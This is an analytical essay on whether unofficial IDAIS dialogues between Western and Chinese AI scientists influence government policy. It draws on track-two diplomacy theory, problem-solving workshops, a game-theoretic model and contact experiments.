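# Unofficial dialogues between Western and Chinese AI scientists, and whether their agreement reaches governments

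## What these meetings are and what it would mean for them to work

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of unofficial meetings at which senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West discuss severe risks from artificial intelligence and sign joint statements. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The four wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare the ground for cooperation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), published by the research organisation that ran the first meeting. Four more meetings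 have followed, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. On the first day Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and others compared research plans, argued over possible rules and agreed on a statement. In it they proposed "red lines", things nobody should build an AI system to do, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving its makers. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers name none of the officials and do not report what any of them did next.

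Scientists from rival countries have now agreed in writing five times that they fear the same thing. Whether their agreement changes what their governments say, agree to and do matters more, and is much harder to determine.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort meetings into "tracks" by how official they are. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) traces this language to a 1981 article in which William Davidson and Joseph Montville distinguished "track two diplomacy" from the traditional work of diplomats.

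Track one means official talks between governments, such as the May 2024 meeting in Geneva where American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first official dialogue on AI. Track two means unofficial talks among people who don't represent a government, though they may have access to officials. While the envoys were in Geneva, a group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand to work on standards for testing military AI. The group included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes both meetings.

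Track 1.5 lies between the two, with officials attending unofficial talks in a private capacity. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace explains in the institute's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* that this lets them go beyond their governments' talking points and try out ideas before they become policy. The second day in Beijing comes close to track 1.5, but the officials heard a finished proposal instead of helping to write one, and the organisers do not say in what capacity the officials came.

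The distinctions between the tracks are blurry. Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, counts a meeting as track two only if it deals with policy problems and its participants have some access to policymakers, which rules out ordinary academic conferences. Kaye concedes that this is close to what others call track 1.5. Without some access, nothing said in the meeting could reach a government, but more access makes it less clear whether participants are speaking for themselves.

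That problem is sharper on the Chinese side. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones. Those connections could limit what they can say and change how foreigners interpret it. The guide describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the March 2024 meeting, as a quasi-governmental body with money from the central government and the city. The signature of a Chinese institute's head on a joint statement may already reflect what the Chinese government will tolerate, while an American professor's probably reveals little about the US government's position.

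Governments like unofficial talks partly because they can disown them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a track two dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability". Officials can therefore also praise a statement and soon forget it.

### What a joint statement can do

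Many track two groups keep their discussions private, but IDAIS participants publish signed statements. Guest and colleagues argue that American and Chinese developers might each neglect safety because each expects the other to. A public statement could weaken that excuse by creating common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other is concerned and knows that the other knows of its own concern.

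Such a statement can contain three things that people often confuse. *Recognition* means treating the other side as a legitimate party whose concerns count. *Acknowledgment of shared concern* means telling the other side that both fear the same danger. *Endorsement* means backing a particular policy.

An invented case shows how they come apart. Two towns, Northbank and Southbank, lie below an old dam.

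- Northbank's council accepts Southbank's council as the proper body to deal with. It studies the letters from Southbank's engineers and replies to each point, but it insists that the dam is sound. This is recognition alone.
- Both councils announce, each in the other's hearing, that they fear the dam will burst. Northbank still maintains that Southbank's councillors rigged their election and refuses to meet them, and neither council has a plan. This is acknowledgment alone.
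- Both councils petition the province to lower the reservoir. Northbank wants the land this would expose, and Southbank wants smaller repair bills. Neither fears a flood, and neither will speak to the other. This is endorsement alone.

Real statements mix these requests. In London in 2026, the IDAIS scientists called on states to recognise the "common threat" from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and to commit to preventing them. The first request is for acknowledgment, despite the word "recognise", because it concerns a danger rather than a rival government. The second is for endorsement.

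None of the three depends on the two sides trusting or liking each other. Edelman says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue rests on mutual interest between governments that do not trust each other on these issues. Kaye similarly says that after the Second World War the French first decided that cooperating with Germany served their national interest, and that friendlier feelings came only after decades of working together. If that is right, a dialogue could work even if its participants remain as suspicious as before.

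The distinction also affects what to look for after a meeting. An official who repeats the scientists' fear acknowledges the same danger they do, but may still reject every rule they propose.

### Five steps from a meeting to a government's conduct

*Transfer* is the usual word for the movement of views, ideas or relationships from an unofficial meeting into official thinking, language or action. Kaye divides it into three stages: participants come to think differently, they adapt foreign ideas to their home setting, and the ideas enter policy. A finer division is more useful here because the last stage covers both putting a phrase in a speech and changing what a government does, and the first is much easier for a government than the second.

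| Step | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' views | People who attend come to see the danger, or the other side, differently | Their views before and after, compared with those of similar people who stayed away |
| Advice to officials | Participants brief officials, send memos or enter government themselves | A dated record of the advice, preferably confirmed by the official who received it |
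| Official language | Governments describe the problem as the participants did | An idea or wording peculiar to the meeting that appears in official texts afterwards and not before |
| Official commitments or channels | Governments make an agreement or set up regular talks | The agreement or channel itself, plus papers or testimony linking it to the meeting |
| Conduct | Governments, and the companies they regulate, act differently | Tests, delays or abandoned projects that earlier plans did not include |

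People who believe in these meetings often offer evidence for an early step as if it proved a later one. Even the evidence for the first step can be weaker than it looks. A signature shows what someone was willing to say in public, but not that the meeting changed their mind, since scientists who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction are likely to be worried already.

A story from the group that met in Thailand comes closer to showing a change. In one exercise, its members imagined that an autonomous weapon had killed another country's pilot because of a fault in its algorithm. They realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the military responsible had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The story is plausible, but it is an American's account of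 what the Chinese participants thought.

Advice to officials is probably the easiest step to document. The American members of the same group met Pentagon officials before they left for Thailand and planned to meet them again on their return. Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Such reports establish that somebody spoke to an official, but not whether the official was persuaded or had heard the same advice from many other people.

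Zhang, one of the IDAIS founders, said after the 2024 meeting in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a source in forming policies and regulations. The organisers published the remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang names no government document there, so the remark is best treated as a lead, which can be checked by comparing the wording of the statements with that of the policies.

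Some evidence for the step of commitments and channels comes from an anonymous member of the Thailand group, who told DefenseScoop that without track two dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. According to the member, officials needed to become comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. But the member was guessing what would have happened without the dialogues, and had a stake in the answer. The claim is also weak evidence for the influence of IDAIS in particular, which had met only once by then.

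Governments may communicate very little through a new channel. Ryan Hass, another participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks with China "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Any claim that the dialogues changed what governments do therefore needs separate evidence.

Influence does not always move down the table in order. Kaye observes that participants occasionally take government posts later and bring their ideas with them, without having to persuade anyone there. Kaye also expects unofficial talks to both reflect and influence official thinking, so a match between a scientists' statement and a later policy might mean that the scientists got the idea from their governments.

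Research on other conflicts gives some reason for low expectations. Paffenholz and Hashem drew on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria, and concluded that transfer there had mostly failed, mainly because official talks had stalled and there was nothing to transfer to. When people did cite successes, they gave few details. Capie (2010), in *When does track two matter?*, studied two well-regarded networks of security experts in East Asia and found little evidence that they had caused the institutional changes that other scholars credited to them. Capie does not rule out such influence, but thinks it is less common than most accounts suggest.

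Unofficial meetings may also have benefits that would barely show up in the table. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a guide for people who fund such dialogues, includes backchannels for use in a crisis and a hedge against political change among the possible benefits. A backchannel that nobody has yet needed does not change official language. A lack of transfer so far would therefore be evidence against the claim that IDAIS is moving governments now, but much weaker evidence against the meetings' value as insurance.

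### The problem of common causes

When official talks follow meetings between scientists, the meetings may not have caused the talks, because a government's decision to engage with a rival may have produced both. Suppose a government decides it would like to talk to a rival about AI. It lets its scientists travel, allows a state-backed institute to host a conference and sends a few officials along. A year later it opens official talks. An observer could conclude that the scientists made the talks possible, even though the diplomats might have met on the same day without them.

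Something like this could have happened with IDAIS. A quasi-governmental institute co-hosted the Beijing meeting, and Chinese officials attended. According to a news report reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, their presence signaled "tacit official endorsement". If the Chinese government already approved of the forum and its message, later Chinese policy consistent with that message is weak evidence that the forum changed anything.

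The common cause could be an outside event rather than a government's decision. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed many people at about the same time, and scientists and officials could have reacted to them independently.

The bias can also run the other way. People often turn to unofficial talks because official relations are bad, so a simple comparison might find these talks clustered around failed diplomacy and make them look useless. Random assignment would solve this, but nobody can randomly assign great powers to hold talks. A reader commenting on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay on the Cold War meetings of scientists, observed that many factors affect both whether unofficial talks are feasible and how the conflict turns out.

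Even where outside contact mattered, it is hard to tell which contact made the difference. Chinese and European experts held four dialogues on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Brookings–Tsinghua group and the group that went to Thailand were also meeting throughout that period. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried by the late 2010s, Chinese participation in international forums such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and purely domestic priorities. Any one dialogue may have contributed to such a result and still have had too small an effect to isolate.

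A dialogue is more likely to have influenced policy, rather than just been well timed, if officials had shown no interest in an idea before the meeting, if the idea was unusual enough that they were unlikely to have found it elsewhere, or if an official with nothing to gain credited the dialogue with it. The evidence would be even stronger if the dialogue went ahead against a government's wishes and its ideas still appeared in that government's policy.

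The following sections draw on theory, experiments, evaluations of peace workshops, histories of Soviet–American meetings, reviews by participants in nuclear dialogues, comparisons of the scientists' statements with official texts, and the record of how official AI talks began. Experiments can show whether meetings cause a change, but they mostly measure only the views of the people who took part. Histories and documents also cover what governments did, though they cannot show what would have happened without the meetings. Participants know what happened in the meetings, but they also have an interest in believing that the meetings mattered.

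## How problem-solving workshops are supposed to change policy

Much of the theory about how unofficial talks could influence governments comes from problem-solving workshops. In these workshops, scholars chair confidential meetings where influential but unofficial members of two hostile groups analyse their conflict instead of bargaining over it. John Burton, a former Australian diplomat turned academic in London, developed the method in the mid-1960s under the name "controlled communication". Herbert Kelman, an American social psychologist, then spent four decades refining it, mostly through work on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

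### Burton's first workshop

Burton's first workshop began in London in December 1965, with participants from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Indonesia was waging a low-level war against the new state of Malaysia, partly over Sabah and Sarawak, two territories on Borneo that Malaysia had absorbed. *The Rationalization of Conflict* (Emery, 1966) is a first-hand account of the meetings, which ran for several months under the auspices of the Tavistock Institute, a London centre that studied groups and organisations.

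The organisers insisted on secrecy and prepared a cover story in case word got out. This was because a politician who openly questions an official position can lose supporters at home and invite the other side to exploit the weakness. The organisers also ruled out making decisions during the discussions. They had learned from earlier conferences that people who expect to reach an agreement discuss only what is likely to be in it, and they wanted participants to explore "mere possibilities". Each participant decided what to report to their own government.

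Emery acknowledges that too many social scientists attended the early meetings, which tempted them to try to impress each other. Some raised Sabah and Sarawak directly, and the participants responded by justifying their governments' public positions. Another asked each side to list its pay-offs, as in bargaining, and both refused. The meetings made progress only when the discussion moved to a related problem, the British forces stationed in Singapore and Malaya. After that, according to Emery, who helped to run the meetings, the parties had little difficulty agreeing about Sabah and Sarawak. The conflict ended later that year, but this is poor evidence for the method, because in the same months as the meetings the Indonesian army was taking power from Sukarno, the president who had started the confrontation.

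Kelman joined the panel of scholars for Burton's next workshop, on Cyprus, in the autumn of 1966. In 1971 Kelman and a colleague, Stephen Cohen, ran a pilot workshop in a graduate seminar they taught at Harvard, and their students served as apprentice members of the third party. Nicholasen's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman* describes the pilot as the model for Kelman's later work. By 2010 Kelman had helped run about 80 workshops and similar events.

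### A Kelman workshop, step by step

Kelman described the usual format in *Pioneers in Peace Psychology* (2010), a journal issue edited by Wessells, McKay and Roe. Each side sends three to six people, and two to four scholars act as the third party. Kelman generally avoided serving officials and looked for people they listen to, such as members of parliament, former ministers and military officers, newspaper editors, and academics who also write for the press. Participants had to come from the political mainstream, be interested in a negotiated solution, and be willing to sit with the other side as equals. The last two requirements exclude the people whose views would be hardest to change, so success with those who come is weak evidence about how hardliners would respond.

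Each group first meets separately with the third party for four or five hours. The joint meeting then lasts two and a half days, often over a weekend.

Kelman had seven ground rules for the workshops. Nobody may reveal outside the room who said what. Participants talk to each other, not to an imagined audience of supporters at home. They try to understand the conflict instead of scoring points, and they treat it as a shared problem without first settling who is to blame. Nobody expects them to reach an agreement. The two sides are equals in that neither may dismiss the other's fears, whatever their power outside the room. The third party helps the discussion along but takes no position on the issues.

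Kelman also refused to tape the sessions, even for research, in case taping interfered with the conversation. This probably made the conversations better, but anyone who wants to know what happened has to rely on the notes and memories of people who were there.

The discussion follows a fixed order:

1. Each side describes the mood at home, the range of opinion there, and where its own members stand within that range.
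2. Each side explains its basic needs and fears. The other side may ask for clarification but may not argue. It then summarises what it has heard, and the speakers correct the summary.
3. Everyone looks for solutions that would meet the needs of both sides.
4. They discuss the political and psychological constraints at home that would make those solutions hard to accept.
5. If there is time, they look for ways around the constraints, including steps that they, their organisations or their governments could take.

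Kelman has participants explain their needs before they discuss solutions, because a solution that ignores those needs will not last. They discuss the political constraints on each side later still, because talking about what the public would never accept tends to stop people from thinking of new ideas. But Kelman considers learning about these constraints extremely important, because people in a bitter conflict find it hard to believe that the other side's leaders have any.

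The third party chooses the participants, enforces the rules and moderates. It may summarise a point, ask for clarification, or suggest that a quarrel in the room follows the same pattern as the wider conflict. Occasionally it offers a concept from social science. Above all, people who do not trust each other can come because they trust the third party to keep what they say confidential.

### Recognition, and what AI scientists need instead

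In the Israeli–Palestinian workshops, recognition meant each side's acceptance that the other exists as a people with legitimate needs. Neither side could take this for granted because, Kelman thought, both saw the conflict as zero-sum, so conceding the other's nationhood seemed to endanger their own. Burton's theory of conflict gave organisers another reason to care about recognition. *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011) explains that Burton counted identity, security and recognition among the basic human needs, and thought them even more fundamental than food and shelter. People may be willing to divide land or money, but on this theory they will keep fighting as long as someone denies them recognition.

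Kelman told Nicholasen about a workshop that stalled because the Israelis wanted help that the Palestinians would not give. An Israeli participant then acknowledged some of the wrongs Israelis had done to Palestinians, and in the next session the two sides began to cooperate. Kelman called this a dramatic case and said change usually builds more slowly. But the participant was admitting wrongs, so the story is little help in predicting what would happen if someone said that both sides feared the same danger.

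Chinese and Western AI scientists usually accept each other as peers from the start. They read each other's papers and often share employers or teachers. Andrew Yao, a founder of IDAIS, taught at Princeton for many years before moving to Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, another founder, had a long career at Microsoft. They would gain little from a weekend spent establishing that the other side consists of real scientists with legitimate concerns.

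Western and Chinese AI scientists may be wrong about the other side's intentions. An American researcher might believe that Chinese laboratories do not care about safety and would use any American delay to get ahead, while a Chinese researcher believes the same about American companies. A meeting can correct such beliefs if they are false. But people who accept an invitation to talk about AI safety probably hold them less strongly than officials and company heads who stay away, so participants would have to do most of the correcting after they go home.

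Several parts of Kelman's method would suit this purpose, particularly the exercise in which each side summarises the other's fears. A Western scientist would have to say what a Chinese colleague fears, and the colleague would say whether that was right. The discussion of constraints matters too, because a laboratory that races under pressure from investors or officials may look from abroad like one that does not care about safety. Confidentiality would let people admit that their own country's safety work is poor. AI scientists have the least need for the long effort to secure mutual recognition.

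Kelman's rule against expecting agreement fits badly with the IDAIS meetings, which are designed to end in a joint statement. If Burton's group was right, participants who have to produce a text will spend their time on what they can all sign, and may never get to the more awkward disagreements. Kelman did later make an exception. Between 1994 and 1999, he and a colleague chaired a working group of Israelis and Palestinians that wrote papers for publication on questions the official negotiators had put off. So publishing something jointly does not rule out serious discussion. But that group held 15 full meetings over five years, which gave it far more time to explore the issues than people have when they draft a statement in a day or two.

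### Two links, one of them usually missing

Even a perfect workshop changes only the people who attend. Nadim Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, separates two links in the reasoning behind the method:

- **From method to participants.** What the organisers do in the room changes how participants see the conflict, or leads them to do something after they leave.
- **From participants to the conflict.** Those changes in a few people alter what happens between the two societies.

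Rouhana, who ran workshops with Kelman in the 1990s, complains that practitioners usually don't explain how participants are supposed to affect the wider conflict. They say that a workshop contributes to resolving a conflict, but not what should change, by what mechanism or by how much. Rouhana exempts Burton's original approach, in which decision-makers would choose the participants and the participants would take a solution back to them. Rouhana warns that neither policymakers nor academics will take the field seriously unless practitioners specify such a route.

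The link from method to participants is already demanding, because participants have to learn something, remember it when they get home and then use it in what they say and do. Of the five steps from a meeting to a government's conduct, this link covers changed views and advice to officials. The link from participants to the conflict covers the later steps, from official language to what governments do.

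Rouhana suggests several ways that participants changed by a workshop might eventually affect a conflict. They can bring new ideas into public debate and say from experience that people on the other side would accept them. Their meetings can get the public used to the idea of talking to an enemy. Some may later become negotiators who already understand the other side. An idea that everyone ignores today can become useful once the balance of power shifts or a stalemate becomes too painful. For this reason, the political scientist Alexander George described such workshops to Rouhana as a capital investment in political ideas.

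These are reasonable hypotheses, but Rouhana accepts that most of the effects can't be measured. Delayed influence is especially hard to test because its supporters can always explain a lack of results by saying the right moment has not come. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance which idea they expect officials to pick up, and under what circumstances.

The scholars who run a workshop are also badly placed to judge its effect on the conflict. The workshop may be their main involvement in the conflict, and Rouhana thinks they can come to mistake one for the other. If a dozen participants learn to trust each other, the scholars may report that trust between the two peoples has improved.

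Cuhadar and Dayton, in *The Social Psychology of Identity and Inter-group Conflict*, make the related point that changing someone's view of a person does not necessarily change their view of that person's group. Psychologists disagree about how to achieve both. Some advise organisers to play down group membership so that people get to know each other as individuals. Others think good feelings spread to the group only if the individual seems typical of it.

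A Chinese scientist who warns about loss of control at an AI dialogue in Venice may strike Western colleagues as sincere but unrepresentative of Chinese AI developers. If typicality matters, those colleagues would then think better of the scientist without changing their minds about what Chinese companies will do. The same warning would be more informative coming from an engineer who works on a leading Chinese model.

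### Changing minds and carrying the change home

*The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) pointed out that the conditions that help people to change during a workshop can make it harder for them to transfer that change to policy, a dilemma that still troubles organisers.

Kelman compromised between free discussion and influence on policy by inviting people who had influence but held no office. A foreign ministry official could act on a new idea, but can't explore it freely because the other side may take any remark as policy. A private citizen can speak freely, but the government may not listen. Some participants later took official roles, including four of the six Palestinians in one workshop, who joined an official negotiating team in 1991.

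Confidentiality creates a similar difficulty. It lets participants admit doubts they would never express in public, but it also keeps them from citing their best evidence when they get home. A participant can tell a minister, "I have reason to think they would accept this", but cannot reveal who said so. The minister has to decide how far to trust the participant's judgement, and could assume the other side was just being polite.

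Workshop participants need to get on well enough to work together, but if they become too close, people at home may stop seeing them as loyal or realistic. Kelman therefore wanted an "uneasy coalition", in which each side trusts that the other wants a solution for its own reasons.

The dilemma may be milder for AI scientists. Israelis and Palestinians had to change their views a good deal before they had anything to pass on to their own side. If scientists on both sides already fear losing control of AI, a dialogue doesn't need to change their views as much, so its organisers can choose participants for their access to officials. The discussion would then be somewhat less frank, which would be a serious loss if the aim were to develop a new plan, but would matter less if the aim were to let each government learn that the other side's experts are worried.

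*Re-entry* is a participant's return to a home community that did not take part in the meeting. Almost everyone there interprets the news from one point of view, and nobody from the other side is present to explain it differently. Rouhana describes "unlearning" in workshops that met repeatedly. Participants could not always apply the insights of one meeting to events that happened before the next, particularly when relations between the two peoples had been bad between meetings.

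People who remember what they learned may still keep quiet about it, because expressing sympathy for an enemy risks accusations of betrayal. Participants may therefore qualify their message so heavily that, in Rouhana's view, it loses much of its effect. For an American AI scientist, the more likely accusation is naivety. If the scientist tells a congressional office that Chinese researchers take safety seriously, staff may reply that Chinese researchers would naturally say that to foreigners.

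Some organisers try to prepare participants to return to their communities. Kaufman, in *Toward Innovative Solutions*, reserves the final phase of a workshop for this. Organisers can also carry some of the ideas themselves. Kelman points out that the organisers, as the third party, watch the ideas develop and may have their own channels for spreading them, and he cites a 2002 article by Cynthia Chataway on the facilitator's role in transferring ideas. In June 2010 one of Kelman's groups asked the third party to take its suggestions to American officials.

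Some practitioners doubt that a neutral facilitator should promote particular proposals, since doing so may look like taking a side. Kelman published analyses of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict for decades and reports no objections from participants, perhaps because the analyses were as even-handed as the workshops. This concern hardly applies to IDAIS, whose conveners sign its statements and campaign for the proposals in them. They are free to lobby governments, but a sceptical official has no neutral witness to ask what the other side really said.

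### Experts who persuade their own governments

The argument so far rests on the assumption that policy changes through relationships between the two sides. A rival account gives more weight to experts' knowledge and their access to government. It centers on the *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and remedies and whose advice governments treat as authoritative. The political scientist Peter Haas developed the idea partly from efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where marine scientists advised ministries, took jobs in them and pushed for stricter pollution controls.

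On this account, scientists can influence their own governments without changing how anyone sees the other side. Ministers who do not understand a new danger ask people who do. If Chinese and American ministers ask experts who believe the same things, they get similar advice and may adopt similar policies. International meetings help the experts agree on a view and on wording, but their influence depends more on their standing at home than on their friendships abroad.

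The two accounts lead to different expectations about IDAIS:

| | If changed relationships matter most | If shared knowledge and access matter most |
|---|---|---|
| What participants bring home | News about what the other side fears and intends | Technical advice about the danger and how to reduce it |
| Whom to invite | People who misjudge the other side and might change | Recognised experts who already advise officials |
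| What officials would later cite | Greater confidence that the other side will act | A better understanding of the risk |
| If the two groups never met | Little would change | Each government might still act on its own experts' advice |

Both accounts could be true of the same meeting, and officials seldom record which kind of information influenced them. The knowledge account is weaker for AI because an epistemic community has the most influence when its members agree, and AI scientists do not all agree about extreme risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed the fear that AI will escape human control. An official who dislikes the IDAIS scientists' advice can find an eminent scientist with different views.

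### When acknowledgment can change a choice

A simple game shows what each kind of information could do. Two governments each choose between racing and taking care, which might mean delaying a dangerous AI system until it is safe. Each cell gives the payoff to "our" government, with higher numbers being better, and the other government faces the same payoffs. The numbers are invented.

| | The other takes care | The other races |
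|---|---|---|
| **We take care** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Each government does best if both take care and worst if it takes care alone, so a government that expects the other to race will race too. Either outcome, both taking care or both racing, is stable once both governments expect it, even though each gets only 2 if both race and 4 if both take care.

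Let *p* be the probability our government assigns to the other government taking care. If we take care, our expected payoff is 4*p*. If we race, it is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Taking care is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3.

Suppose our government starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the other will race. Taking care is then worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. If it becomes convinced that the other has an 80% chance of taking care, taking care is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it takes care instead. It switches because it has learned what the other government is likely to do, without any change in the payoffs or anyone having to persuade it to be generous.

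For both governments to take care, each has to expect the other to do so, and to know that the other expects the same of it. If our government secretly discovers that the other would like to take care, but the other still expects us to race, the other will race, and if we realise this, so will we. A public joint statement might create the common knowledge both governments need, but two private briefings could not.

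The statement also has to be credible. A government that has already decided to race gets 3 if the other takes care and only 2 if the other races, so it gains by professing concern about safety whether or not it means it. A sensible rival will therefore give little weight to such statements and look for actions that a racer would be reluctant to take, such as opening laboratories to inspectors or visibly delaying a product.

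If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Taking care is still worth 4*p*, which is smaller for every value of *p*. Even a government that was certain of the other's good intentions would race, because it would get 5 from racing and only 4 from taking care. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and no acknowledgment can solve it, because neither government is racing out of fear of the other.

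The payoffs have to change instead, and an agreement with inspections and penalties could change them. If a country that raced alone could expect to lose 2 points through sanctions, its payoff would fall back to 3 and the game would again be an assurance game. Scientists could also persuade a government that it had misjudged the payoffs. A country that wins the race with a system it cannot control may gain nothing. A government that came to believe this would place less value on racing alone, even if it learned nothing new about its rival.

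The relationship account and the knowledge account therefore complement each other. Meetings that correct mistaken beliefs about the other side raise *p*, while expert advice about the danger lowers the apparent reward for racing. If governments believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the scientists' advice has to come before acknowledgment can help.

### What scientists' fears reveal about their governments

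Scientists sign the dialogues' statements, but governments decide policy. A scientist's concern is only partial evidence of what their government wants. Governments also care about economic growth, military strength and prestige, and might accept a risk that their scientists find appalling. They may not have heard their scientists' advice, or may have preferred someone else's.

Scientists' signatures on a statement are stronger evidence that their government is careful if a racing government would be less likely to allow them. Suppose again that our government starts out 50% confident that the foreign government is careful. If a careful government would let its leading scientists sign 90% of the time, and a racing one 60% of the time, seeing the signatures should raise our estimate to 60%. That is below the 2/3 we need, so we still race. If a racing government would allow the signatures only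 30% of the time, our estimate rises to 75% and we take care.

By the same reasoning, an American professor's signature should barely change a Chinese official's estimate of whether the American government intends to race, since the professor would probably sign either way. A signature from the head of a state-backed Chinese institute is more informative only if a Chinese government intent on racing would have forbidden it. Such a government might allow it, since a non-binding statement would do it little harm and could encourage its rivals to slow down.

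## Experiments on contact, listening and acknowledgment

Researchers have run experiments on several parts of the process by which a meeting might influence a government. In some, they randomly assign people either to talk to a member of the other group or not to. With enough people, the two sets should be much alike beforehand, so a difference afterwards probably comes from the conversation.

Many of these experiments test the *contact hypothesis*. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially if the groups meet as equals, work together towards a common goal and have the approval of some authority. Dialogues between AI scientists meet these conditions fairly well. The participants are peers who have to agree on a text, and the Beijing meeting had a state-backed co-host. The organisers can therefore expect good relations during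 the meetings, but the evidence about what happens afterwards is less encouraging.

### How long changes last

*Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) studied people who had attended a four-day peace workshop during Sri Lanka's long ethnic conflict. A year after the workshop, they showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than two comparison groups who had not attended. They also gave more money to help that group's poor children, which is stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because it cost them money.

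The finding depends on how similar the groups were before the workshop. Someone who spends four days discussing peace with the other side may already be unusually sympathetic, and might have given more money anyway.

Random assignment deals with this problem, but researchers can rarely assign people to anything as demanding as a four-day workshop, so they usually study much shorter encounters.

### Being heard

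In Kelman's workshops, each side summarised the other's fears. Bruneau and Saxe (2012) tested a short version of this exercise in *The power of being heard*. In their terms, a person who describes their own group's difficulties to a member of the other group is "perspective-giving", and the member who summarises that description is "perspective-taking".

Their first experiment took place in Phoenix six months after Arizona passed a controversial law against illegal immigration. The participants, 47 White Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants, thought they were testing translation software. Each exchanged text messages over a silent video link with a stranger from the other group, who secretly worked for the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to write about their own group's worst problems and read the stranger's summary, or to summarise what the stranger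 had written. Before and after the exchange, which lasted 20 to 30 minutes, participants answered nine questions about the other group, hidden among about 50 other questions, on 100-point scales.

Bruneau and Saxe then repeated the experiment with 65 Palestinians in Ramallah and 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv. They added a control condition in which people read an essay from the other side and wrote one of their own but got no reply. The table gives the average change in attitudes towards the other group, in points out of 100.

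| | Described their own group's troubles and read a summary | Summarised the other group's troubles | Read and wrote, with no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | +2.9 | +6.8 | Not tested |
| Mexican immigrants | +1.5 | −4.2 | Not tested |
| Israelis | +2.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Palestinians | +8.2 | +1.5 | About 0 |

The most striking result came from Palestinians, who thought better of Israelis after an Israeli had summarised their complaints, even though the Israeli expressed no agreement and the Palestinians knew the summary was part of the task. Palestinians in the control condition wrote at least as much about the same subjects, but their view of Israelis did not change. So the benefit seems to have come from being heard rather than from voicing complaints. Palestinians who thought the summary was good tended to change more. Whether they found the Israeli likeable made no clear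 difference.

Other results in the table are less reliable. The Israelis' scores did not differ significantly between conditions, and the Mexican immigrants' gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Summarising a White American's troubles made the immigrants' attitudes worse.

Bruneau and Saxe suspect that power explains the pattern. Members of a dominant group seldom have to think about how things look to the other side, so listening teaches them something. Members of a weaker group already think about the other side's view all the time, but are rarely heard. The explanation is plausible, but Bruneau and Saxe did not measure how powerful participants felt.

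The effects were also brief. When the Israelis and Palestinians answered the questions again a week later, no significant change remained. The encounter had been unusually favourable, because the researchers had told their assistants to avoid any aggression. The Sri Lankan results suggest that a dialogue with repeated meetings over several days might do better, but participants in a real dialogue can also be rude to each other.

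The finding probably does not apply to AI scientists. Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio have no trouble getting a hearing, and if the effect depends on power, neither side of IDAIS has much to gain from the exercise. Some Chinese scientists may feel differently about particular subjects, such as US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese researcher might value hearing an American describe accurately how those restrictions look from Beijing. But a few scientists feeling better about each other would not change the restrictions.

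Two of the nine questions for Israelis and Palestinians concerned trust, and one of those asked whether the other side would keep written agreements. This kind of trust matters more for AI than warmth does, because in the assurance game a government takes care only if it thinks the other probably will too. The Palestinians' average score on the two trust questions rose after an Israeli summarised their views. If a brief exchange can shift such expectations at all, a longer one between better-informed people might shift them for longer. But experts who follow the other country's policies closely may be harder to sway than volunteers with an average age of 24.

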